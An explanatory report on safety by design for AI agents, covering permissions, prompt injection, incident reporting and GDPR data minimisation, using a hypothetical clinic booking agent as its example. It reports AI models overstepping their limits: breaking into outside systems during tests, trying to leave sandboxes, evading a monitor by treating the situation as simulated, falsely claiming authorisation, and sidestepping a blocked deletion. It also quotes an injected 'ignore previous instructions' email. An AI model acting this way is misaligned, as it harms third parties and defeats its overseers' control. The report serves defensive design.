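# Safety by design for AI agents: data protection, exception handling and learning from incidents

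## What an AI agent is and how it can cause harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using software tools. A chatbot asked for a cheaper phone contract writes advice, while an agent with a browser and a payment card can compare the offers, cancel the old contract and sign the new one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new abilities in 2024 and 2025. Programmers were the first to adopt agents, and businesses are now also trying them in customer service, sales and finance. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can do damage before anyone has read its output. Safety by design means structuring a system to remove or limit such hazards before anyone uses it.

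Regulators and companies have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found technical inaccuracies in every one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system underlies the European Union's AI Act. Its paper *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed, while "agentic AI" usually means several agents working together. Staufer and colleagues needed a test they could apply to real products. Among other things, an agent had to be able to use tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions and to change things on a computer as well as read them. They also point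 out that verbs like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply intention or consciousness.

### One run, step by step

A hypothetical medical clinic uses an AI agent to book appointments. The agent reads the appointment calendar, the patient records and the clinic's shared mailbox, which anyone can write to. It can change bookings and send messages in the clinic's name.

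The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, does that. It passes information to the model and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests to do something, such as read a file or send a message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and scaffold work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the invented clinic's agent runs on the same loop. Suppose a patient has written to ask for an appointment next week instead of Thursday.

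1. The scaffold assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains the clinic's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the goal: deal with the new mail.
2. The model produces a tool call asking for the unread messages. The scaffold checks that the agent may have them, opens the mailbox and adds the patient's message to the end of the prompt.
3. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now requests the patient's record. The record joins the prompt too.
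4. The model requests next week's free appointments, and the scaffold adds the list.
5. The model requests a change of booking. The scaffold makes it, and Thursday's slot is open to somebody else.
6. The model requests a confirmation message, and the scaffold sends it.
7. The model produces plain text with no tool call in it ("One appointment moved"), and the loop ends.

That makes five tool calls and six passes through the model. Real runs can be far longer; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message. Codex resends the whole history with every request, so the growing prompt serves as the agent's working memory.

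This memory is limited by the context window, the most text a model can handle in one pass. When a run nears that limit, the scaffold replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this process, and advises customers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts with each request. If a receptionist at the invented clinic typed "don't discuss appointments with relatives" at nine in the morning, the rule could be gone by the afternoon. Some scaffolds also save material from one session and load it in a later one, which is convenient but allows a false entry to affect runs long after the one in which it arrived.

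An agent can also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which is another loop with its own prompt. In Anthropic's software, the sub-agent returns only its final answer, which saves space in the main agent's prompt but leaves out the steps behind the answer. For example, suppose the clinic's agent delegates the search for a patient's record. The sub-agent finds two patients called Maria Santos, picks one and returns a record number. The main agent's prompt doesn't show that the sub-agent found two matches and chose between them.

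Permissions are the rules by which the scaffold decides whether to carry out a tool call, usually by allowing it, blocking it or asking a person first. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who always lets the agent read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. The rules sit outside the model, so a forbidden action is not carried out even if the model requests it. The scaffold returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, and the model, according to Anthropic's documentation, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a clinic blocked "delete booking" but allowed "change booking", the agent might get rid of an unwanted appointment by moving it to the year 2090. One set of limits also may not cover every tool. The sandbox in Codex, a restricted area in which commands run, applies only to the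 agent's own command-line tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Chatbots cause harm mostly through people who act on their output, such as someone who asks for code, receives malicious code and runs it. An agent can run the code itself. Staufer and colleagues treat this direct effect on the world as a source of new risks. It also removes the person who reads an answer and decides whether to act on it, a safeguard that hardly anyone had to design.

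The length of the chain also matters. If the hypothetical agent opens the wrong record in its third step, every later step builds on that mistake, though each may look correct on its own. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without error about 82% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. These figures overstate how often agents fail, because agents can notice and repair errors. A programming agent can run its tests, see three failures, edit the file and run the tests again, but there is no such test for mail sent to the wrong patient.

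An agent combines tools, sub-agents and outside data as it runs, and Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that the circumstances behind a failure may never have existed during development or testing. The clinic could test its agent on a thousand sample emails and still not have tested it with the calendar half migrated to a new system and a laboratory's automatic replies filling the mailbox.

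A model that passes safety tests as a chatbot may still be unsafe as an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are in a chat. Yet only four of the 30 agents in the Index came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

The best figures on how much agents do unsupervised cover only one company's models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, along with sessions of the company's own programming agent, Claude Code. Half of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Among the customers' agents, 80% of tool calls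 came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

These numbers are mildly reassuring, but Claude did the classifying, nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the data are from early 2026 at the latest. Even 0.8% of a million calls is about 8,000 irreversible actions. An agent like the invented clinic's would do more worrying work, because it sends messages to patients and because retrieving medical records was among the riskier uses in the study, at 4.4 on a scale of ten.

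### Who builds it, who uses it and who is affected

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. Often one company builds the model and another builds the agent. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use. In the invented example, a small software firm has built the booking agent on a large laboratory's model, and the clinic deploys the agent. The receptionists, who set its tasks and read its summaries, are the users.

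Patients are third parties who did not choose the agent and cannot change its settings. It handles their records even if they never write to the mailbox. They may not know it exists, since Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not by default tell users or third parties that they are AI.

Each of these parties has only some of the information about the agent. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session, so the model's developer may process every step of a run without being able to tell that the steps belong together. The clinic can see its bookings but knows little about how the model was trained and tested. Public documents would not help it much, because the Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

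### Three routes to harm

An agent can do harm simply because it has more access than its task needs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a case in which a user gave an agent remote control of a computer through SSH, a standard way to send commands to another machine. The agent made changes the user had not intended and left the computer unusable, although nobody had attacked the agent. In the clinic, an agent needs only a name, a contact address and a list of free slots to move an appointment. If it can also read diagnoses, it may include one in a confirmation message sent to an address that the patient shares with family.

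An agent can also cause harm by responding badly to a situation that nobody planned for. Engineers call a condition that stops a task from proceeding as planned an exception. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that bases its advice on each customer's order history. When the order system temporarily refuses further requests, the agent gives generic advice instead, and the customer can't tell the difference. A worse failure could occur at the invented clinic if the calendar failed after the agent had cancelled Thursday's appointment but before it had booked the new one, and the patient still received a confirmation. Pausing to ask a person would prevent this, but an agent that pauses at every doubt doesn't save anyone work. Anthropic distinguishes missing information that an agent can look up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, and says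 that training models to tell them apart is an open challenge.

The remaining route to harm is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Ezell and colleagues report that security testers planted instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

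Such a trick can work because, in the loop, the scaffold adds whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that holds the deployer's instructions, and the model receives all of it as text. Scaffolds label the parts of the prompt, and Codex, for instance, ranks system and developer messages above user messages. But a model has to learn to respect the ranking, and today's models do so imperfectly. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers, but it doesn't guarantee that these measures will stop every attack.

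Pustozerova and colleagues note that the research literature on attacks against AI is extensive, but few attacks have been documented in real operation because criminals mostly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. They still want defences because a successful attack could do so much damage. The damage depends heavily on what the agent has access to. For example, an attacker who plants an instruction to send out tomorrow's patient list achieves little if the clinic's agent can write only to the address on the patient's own file.

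### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used vocabulary for such events comes from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, including mental health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights or legally protected fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or to property, communities or the environment. Property includes money and an organisation's reputation, and misuse counts as well as malfunction. Small incidents can also add up to a serious one, which matters for AI agents because they can repeat the same error hundreds of times within a few hours.

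An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses, meaning events that could have led to harm but did not, count as hazards in this scheme.

Suppose the invented agent sends one Maria Santos the details of the other's appointment. This is an incident because a patient's health information has gone to a stranger, in breach of the patient's right to privacy. If a receptionist has to approve each message and catches the wrong address before it is sent, it is a near miss. The agent's standing permission to read every record in full can be a hazard from the day the clinic switches the agent on, because a hazard does not require an event.

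*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" more broadly than the OECD does, for events that "did or could have caused harm", including near misses. Under this definition the clinic has had two incidents with its messages, rather than the one counted under the OECD's.

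## What safety by design means, and the argument for it

The invented clinic's agent has access to full patient records. The clinic could instruct the agent to leave diagnoses out of its messages, or scan outgoing mail for them. It could also ask the software firm for a record tool that returns only a name and a contact address. The narrower tool is safety by design because it removes the hazard through the system's structure. The agent can't send a diagnosis to the wrong person if it never receives one.

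### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than AI agents and arguably comes from chemical engineering. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England. Four years later the British engineer Trevor Kletz drew lessons from the disaster in an article titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He recommended that plants hold less dangerous material, rather than surround a large stock of it with alarms and safety valves. He later called this approach inherent safety.

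Engineers usually list four ways to achieve it. They can minimise the amount of dangerous material, substitute something less dangerous, moderate the conditions, for example by diluting a chemical, or simplify the plant so that there is less to go wrong. All four have rough counterparts in the clinic. The narrower record tool minimises the data the agent holds. Fixed message templates could substitute for free text, a cap of one changed booking per email would moderate the effect of a mistake, and leaving out a bulk-mailing tool would simplify the system.

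Workplace safety agencies rank protective measures similarly. Their hierarchy of hazard controls places measures that keep working without anyone's attention at the top, and those that people must apply correctly every time at the bottom.

| Control, most reliable first | In a workplace | In the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Do the job at ground level instead of at a height | Give the agent no access to diagnoses |
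| Substitution | Clean with water and detergent instead of a flammable solvent | Send fixed templates instead of free text |
| Engineering control | Draw off fumes with a hood | Have the scaffold refuse any address that is not on the patient's file |
| Administrative control | Train workers and put up warning signs | Ask a receptionist to approve each message |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves and overalls | Tell patients to ring the clinic about any odd message |

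The clinic's column is only an analogy, but it puts human approval, probably the best-known safeguard for AI agents, near the bottom, because approval works only while the receptionist is paying attention. An instruction in the prompt belongs on the same level because it is like a warning sign for the model. The agencies don't treat the ranking as a rigid rule, though. Workers who remove asbestos can't eliminate it from the job, so they rely heavily on protective equipment. Similarly, a booking agent can't do its job without the ability to change bookings.

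Computer scientists developed related ideas while working out how several people could share one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. The most famous, least privilege, is to give every program and user only the access the job requires. Another, complete mediation, is to check every access to every object. Under a third, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because designers make mistakes. If designers leave an entry out of a list of permitted actions, the system refuses something harmless and a user soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions lets something harmful through, perhaps unnoticed. The clinic used a list of forbidden actions, which blocked "delete booking" but still allowed an appointment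 in the year 2090.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and practitioners have adopted them selectively. Smith (2012) concludes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege became a staple of information security, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive".

The current official version is "secure by design". *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and nine other agencies, asks manufacturers to make products that reasonably protect against intruders from the start, so that customers don't have to keep repairing them. One of its examples is a structural fix for a flaw in many websites, which paste what a visitor types into a form into a database command. An attacker can type a piece of a command, and the database will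 run it. CISA recommends parameterised queries rather than trying to filter out suspicious input. With these, the program passes the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database treats the input purely as data, whatever the attacker has typed.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but language models have no reliable equivalent of the parameterised query, because the deployer's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one text. An agent's scaffold therefore has to separate instructions from data, for instance through information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and restricts where it may go.

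CISA's guidance is about attackers. Safety by design also covers the kind of accidents Kletz studied, such as an agent opening the record of the wrong Maria Santos.

### Filters, training and legal compliance

An add-on safeguard is a check attached to a system whose structure still allows the harm. A filter that scans the clinic's outgoing mail for diagnoses is an add-on, even if the software firm planned it from the first day, because the agent still has the diagnoses and can send them whenever the filter misses one. The boundary isn't always sharp. A scaffold that compares each recipient with the patient's file also performs a check, but it applies a fixed rule to every message and doesn't have to judge what the message means. The firm could go further and build a sending tool that accepts only a patient number and looks up the address without the model's involvement, so that the model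 couldn't even request a different address.

Safety training makes a model less likely to request some tool calls, while the scaffold's structure determines what happens when the model requests one anyway. The two can support each other, but training a model to refuse suspicious instructions does not limit what the agent is able to do.

Legal compliance is also distinct from safety by design, though the law can require it. Article 25 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does so for personal data. But a legal definition may be looser than an engineer's. New Jersey makes certain chemical plants review whether they could use "inherently safer" technology, and its definition is broad enough to include procedures, which Kletz would have classed as controlling a hazard that is still there. The clinic could also limit its agent very tightly and still break the law by using patients'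 data without a legal basis.

### The argument in outline

The case for safety by design in AI agents rests on four premises:

1. An agent can do irreversible harm before anyone reviews its work.
2. Some guarantees depend on a system's structure, and no outside check can supply them.
3. Evidence that nobody records at the time is lost.
4. Changes cost more the later they come.

If these premises are true, a developer who adds safeguards only after problems appear will act too late to prevent some harms, be unable to rule out others, lack evidence about what went wrong, and spend more. Some of the premises are stronger than others, and the argument does not need all of them.

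### Harm before review

An agent can send a message or move a booking within seconds, and anyone who reviews the run finds out afterwards, sometimes months later. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into outside systems during a security test in January.

A sceptic could reply that irreversible actions are rare enough for a person to approve each one in advance. They made up only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study of its customers' agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and international partners, makes a similar recommendation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it asks for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as deleting critical records.

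This reply is sensible, but anyone who makes it has accepted most of the argument, because approval in advance requires a scaffold that holds a tool call until a person answers. Somebody has to decide beforehand which calls to hold, and that is a decision about the system's structure. The 0.8% is also a poor guide for the clinic, where a large part of the agent's work is sending confirmation messages, which nobody can unsend. Even a cancelled appointment can be restored only until another patient takes the slot.

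### What a filter cannot guarantee

Suppose the clinic installs a filter that stops 99% of prompt injections, and an attacker sends 100 of them. The filter stops any one attack with probability 0.99. If the attacks are independent, it stops all 100 with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is about even after 69 attacks and 63% after 100. If it stops 99.9%, the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attacks, which an attacker can easily send with a mailing program.

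If the agent has no permission to send anything, an injected instruction may still lead the model to request a message to a stranger, but the scaffold has no tool to send it. The probability of a leak by that path is zero, however many attacks occur.

The 63% figure assumes that attacks are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next. If an attacker sends 100 copies of the same text and the filter always treats identical texts alike, then either all of them fail or all of them succeed. The chance of at least one success falls to 1%, although in that case all 100 get through. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, since expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. A skilled attacker raises the chance of a success by studying which messages fail and rewording the next one. The filter's 99% may also come from a test on last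 year's attacks. The 63% therefore illustrates how small failure rates accumulate and shouldn't be read as a forecast for any real filter.

A deployer can stack filters, but the benefit depends on whether they fail independently. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 10,000, and the chance that any of 100 attacks gets past both is about 1%. That would be good enough for many purposes, but there is reason to doubt that the misses are independent. Two filters with similar training will tend to miss similar attacks. A monitor can also repeat the errors of the model it watches. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of a serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged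 about half.

Structural safeguards can also fail. That incident and three others happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that concentrating on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" can produce false confidence in the whole system. Even if the clinic's agent had no sending tool, it could still copy a diagnosis into a calendar entry that other patients can see.

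The premise can therefore support a guarantee about only one path, provided the software works as intended. The guarantee is still useful because an engineer can check that condition. For example, an engineer can check whether a test machine can reach the internet before the test begins. No comparable inspection can show that a filter will recognise the next attack.

### Evidence that disappears

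The scaffold may discard an agent's prompt once a run is over. Suppose a sub-agent picked one of two people named Maria Santos. Unless the scaffold saved the sub-agent's steps, nobody can find out later that there were two people with that name.

Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because the mailbox and the calendar have changed in the meantime and a model can respond differently to the same input. In one of the incidents that Anthropic studied, a model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When researchers restarted it from points in the same record, it carried on in most of the reruns. Asking the model for an explanation is not much better. When researchers asked another model whether it had authorisation for what it was doing, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they went on to ask who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's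 system, the model always answered that the actions were not permitted.

Logging should be planned before an agent is deployed, even though a deployer can switch it on later. A log switched on in June has no record of what the agent did in May. A log is also of little help if the parts of the system don't pass along a common identifier that ties the steps of a run together, and adding one means changing all of those parts. A complete log of the clinic's agent would create a second copy of the patients' medical data, which is a hazard of its own and a good reason to choose in advance what to keep and for how long.

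It also matters who can alter the log. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that designers seldom used a reliable record of break-ins in place of more elaborate prevention, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. An agent with general write access to the clinic's computer could overwrite its own log by accident. Keeping the log out of its reach again depends on the agent's permissions.

### Does it cost more to fix things late?

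Programmers have said for decades that a mistake costs far more to fix late than early. Boehm and Basili (2001) put this first in their *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that repairing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than repairing it during requirements and design. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites a range of 50 to 200 times from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio. The claim goes back to the 1970s, when Barry Boehm collected figures from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs, the telephone company GTE and the defence contractor TRW.

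*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for evidence of this claim and found surprisingly little. It identified nine sources with data from real projects, but most were old, and the underlying data was often no longer available. A 2004 report on NASA projects had listed nine studies in support of the claim, but only one, Boehm's, used actual data, and several were made-up examples.

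They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The median time to fix a mistake in the requirements was 13 minutes during a requirements review and 24 during system testing, a far smaller increase than the old figures predict. For design mistakes, the median was 11 minutes in a design review and 13 in system testing. Only one difference was statistically distinguishable from noise. Mistakes made in planning took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 when they surfaced in the testing of individual program units.

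The study's data stop before delivery, which is a considerable gap because the factor of 100 in Boehm and Basili's list is for repairs after delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older work also reported steep rises before delivery, up to a hundredfold on large projects, so they should have seen some sign of this. That seems fair, but their projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people, and every team used the same development method, which puts a lot of effort into catching mistakes early. They accept that the effect may persist in very large systems and for the basic architecture on which everything else depends.

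The two sides disagree less than the slogan implies. Boehm and Basili themselves put the ratio nearer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and they say good architecture can greatly reduce it even in large, critical ones by confining most repairs to small, separate modules.

As a general rule, the claim that late changes cost more is weak, and advocates of safety by design shouldn't lean on the factor of 100. The claim is more plausible for changes to parts of a system that people or other programs depend on. The clinic's supplier can reword a message template in a few minutes at any time, but replacing the tool that returns whole patient records is harder if, a year later, receptionists and two other programs rely on what it returns. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned a similar doubt about whether anyone could make an unprotected system secure if this meant changing its fundamental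 design decisions. Figures for changes of this kind are scarce. In one missile defence project with a million lines of code, cited by Menzies and colleagues, changes to the design took about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests, which is a modest increase.

Counting the minutes programmers spend on a late repair also leaves out what may be the worst consequence of the delay, the harm the agent does to patients in the meantime. But the premise about harm before review already covers this. Even if the premise about late changes failed completely, the other three would still give a developer reason to build limits, approvals and records into an agent before it starts work.

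### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Some critics who accept this argument will still doubt that designers can remove hazards beforehand. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that an agent combines tools and data in ways that may never have come up in testing. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would mean showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

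However, designers can limit access without foreseeing what might cause a failure, as long as they know which outcome would be bad. If the clinic's agent can't read diagnoses, no prompt injection, mix-up between two patients, software bug or unforeseen problem can make it disclose them. This also makes a default of no access useful in a large system, where designers will inevitably overlook some items.

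The reply applies only to what the agent doesn't need. The booking agent has to be able to move appointments, so it can move the wrong one, and no permission setting will prevent that. A limit can also create a hazard. If the agent can write only to the address on file, a patient who has just changed address may miss an urgent message. Safety by design therefore has to include ways of dealing with surprises as well as preventing them.

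### Limits make an agent less useful

Without access to medical records, the clinic's agent can't tell that a patient needs a double appointment, an interpreter or a room with a hoist. Better tools can fix some of this. For example, a field containing "20 minutes, room 3" reveals much less than a diagnosis. But a general office assistant that is supposed to help with anything will need broad access, so structural safeguards are less useful there.

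The Australian guidance advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Starting with narrow access is also practical. If the clinic later finds that the agent needs another field, it can add one and will know why it did so. Taking away access that the agent has had for a year is more likely to break something.

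But designers can't just make the limits stricter. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection must be easy to use, so that people apply it routinely and correctly. A receptionist who finds the agent useless under strict limits may give it the password to a colleague's account. The agent can then bypass the limits, and the clinic no longer knows what it can reach.

People can also misjudge how much a safety measure reduces usefulness. While developing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises meant to teach respect for boundaries, and another without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now considers the decision a mistake and no longer thinks the exercises were particularly to blame for the laziness. The two versions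 were also hard to compare, because the more popular one had been trained not to ask unnecessary questions as well. This decision concerned training rather than permissions, but a deployer who removes an inconvenient limit could easily make the same error.

### Will better models make structure unnecessary?

If models become reliable enough, perhaps nobody will need to restrict them. We already let experienced doctors read whole patient records because we trust them to use the information properly.

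There is some evidence of progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its models in a simulation of the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had caused the most serious of the four incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. A separate test measured how often models tried to leave a restricted area without permission. The rate was 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

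Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady downward trend, so these numbers should not be extrapolated to zero. Several older models did better than the newest ones in the replicated situation. Claude Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%.

Anthropic has doubts about what the test shows. An automated system ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment. The company doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke it, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, occur in ordinary use. The results also depend on details of how the automated system works, so the company is wary of ranking its models too finely. And the models took severely harmful actions only when they treated the situation as in some way fake in their written reasoning. They were partly correct,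 since it was a simulation, and it's hard to say how they would behave if they took a situation to be real. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and nobody would have in nearly everything a booking agent does.

So the figure of about 30% is weak evidence of how often an agent in a clinic would cause serious harm. The case for structure doesn't depend on that figure, because the arithmetic of the filter applies to models as well. If a far better model did something seriously wrong in only one run out of 10,000, an agent using it for 200 runs a day would still do so about seven times a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the agent can do those seven times.

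Anthropic supports both training and structure. It believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it also says that a model should behave properly when other layers of protection fail. A better model may well justify wider permissions, but it is hard to know when a model is reliable enough to have them. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and the company says that building tests that are representative of a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem. The clinic is much less able to measure its agent's failure rate, but it can find out in an afternoon which tools the agent has.

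## Data protection by design: which personal data an agent may use

A list of tools shows which data an agent can reach, but not whether it may use that data. In the European Union this depends largely on *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable living person, and counts even reading such data as processing. If the invented clinic were in the EU and its agent opened a full patient record just to move an appointment, the clinic could be breaking the law even if the agent never shared the data.

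### What Article 25 requires

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Here the controller is the clinic. The software firm is a processor if it handles the data only on the clinic's behalf.

The first paragraph of *Article 25 Data protection by design and by default* requires controllers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", such as pseudonymisation, to put data protection principles into effect. Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes that can be traced back only with separately held information. This duty applies both when controllers choose the means of processing and during the processing itself, so the clinic's duty begins while it is still comparing products. How much the clinic has to do depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and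 the risks to people. This makes the rule adaptable, but a small clinic will struggle to know in advance what is enough.

Under the second paragraph, a system should by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to the amount of data, what the system does with it, how long it keeps it and who can see it. The booking agent should therefore start with access only to the data it needs, rather than start with access to everything and leave the clinic to switch things off.

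*Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) describes the article as requiring core principles to be built into the design and development of systems. But the duty falls on controllers, and a controller such as a clinic doesn't develop its own software. Its main influence is over which product it buys and how it sets that product up.

Four principles matter most for agents:

- **Purpose limitation:** collect data for stated purposes and don't use it in ways incompatible with them.
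- **Data minimisation:** use only data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.
- **Storage limitation:** don't keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires.
- **Security:** protect data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.

Health data also belongs to the GDPR's special categories, which a controller may process only under additional conditions.

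### Why secrecy and security are not enough

Data protection covers personal information even when it isn't secret. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, gives a non-AI example in *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026). Three domestic workers applied for loans and gave the lenders their employers' names, home addresses and telephone numbers. After the workers defaulted, the employers received messages or overdue notices about debts that weren't theirs. The workers had good reason to know these details, but the regulator found that all three had broken the rule against using personal data for a new purpose without consent.

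An AI agent can make the same mistake with a patient's telephone number. The clinic holds the number to contact the patient about appointments. An agent that enters it in a supplier's marketing form misuses it, even if the number is in the phone book.

Security is only one of the data protection principles. The clinic could encrypt every record and guard every password and still let its agent read diagnoses for no reason. Minimisation also helps security by leaving less for an intruder to steal.

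### Open-ended goals

Regulators have started applying these principles to agents, mostly in documents that create no new obligations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, covers agents in its yearly survey of emerging technology, the *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report in January 2026 that, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, is explicitly not guidance. In February, Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published 71 pages of practical advice, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Hong Kong's PCPD added nine recommendations in August.

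Purpose limitation depends on a controller being able to say beforehand what it will use data for, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. The EDPS warns that it may be hard to determine in advance what data an agent will gather and why, and that the agent may find new uses for it. In the *Data protection and privacy risks* chapter of its report, the ICO worries that organisations may define their purposes so broadly that anything an agent does will fit.

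The clinic's instruction to "deal with the new mail" is too broad, because the mailbox might contain a job application, a complaint about a doctor and a set of blood results. "Arrange, move and confirm appointments" is specific enough that somebody could check the agent's work against it.

Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, regards the difficulty as fundamental, because privacy law depends on assumptions about consent and purpose that open-ended systems disrupt. The AEPD is less worried, and treats an agent as a means of processing, never as a purpose. If an agent replaces an employee who booked business trips, and consults the same services as the employee did, the data processing stays the same. This seems right for the booking agent, whose purpose existed before the agent did. Minssen's worry has more force for a general assistant, which people buy because they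 don't know what they will ask of it.

### Broad access

The ICO says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could get the answer by downloading the list, which would also give it the names of all the other guests, or by asking the organiser about this one person.

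The AEPD also recommends applying minimisation to each operation within a task. The step that checks an email for grammatical errors doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the email needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. Similarly, the clinic's agent can look up next week's free appointments without using any data about the patient.

Minimisation is harder when an agent can infer data it wasn't given. The ICO warns that agents may infer special category data even when their purpose doesn't involve any. If the clinic uses one room only for dialysis, three bookings a week in that room reveal a diagnosis that isn't recorded in the calendar. The clinic could use neutral room codes, but the pattern of visits would remain.

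### Long memory

An agent's long-term memory can hold facts about people, records of past cases and rules it has learned for its work. The AEPD describes two extreme ways to organise it. In one, everything goes into a single store and the agent decides what to use. In the other, the memory has separate compartments for each purpose, case and user. With a single store, something one patient wrote in a complaint could turn up while the agent is answering another patient.

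The AEPD recommends strict deadlines for deletion and an option to switch long-term memory off. It distinguishes switching memory off from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored. Such a prompt leaves the data in place, and storage limitation applies to keeping data as well as using it.

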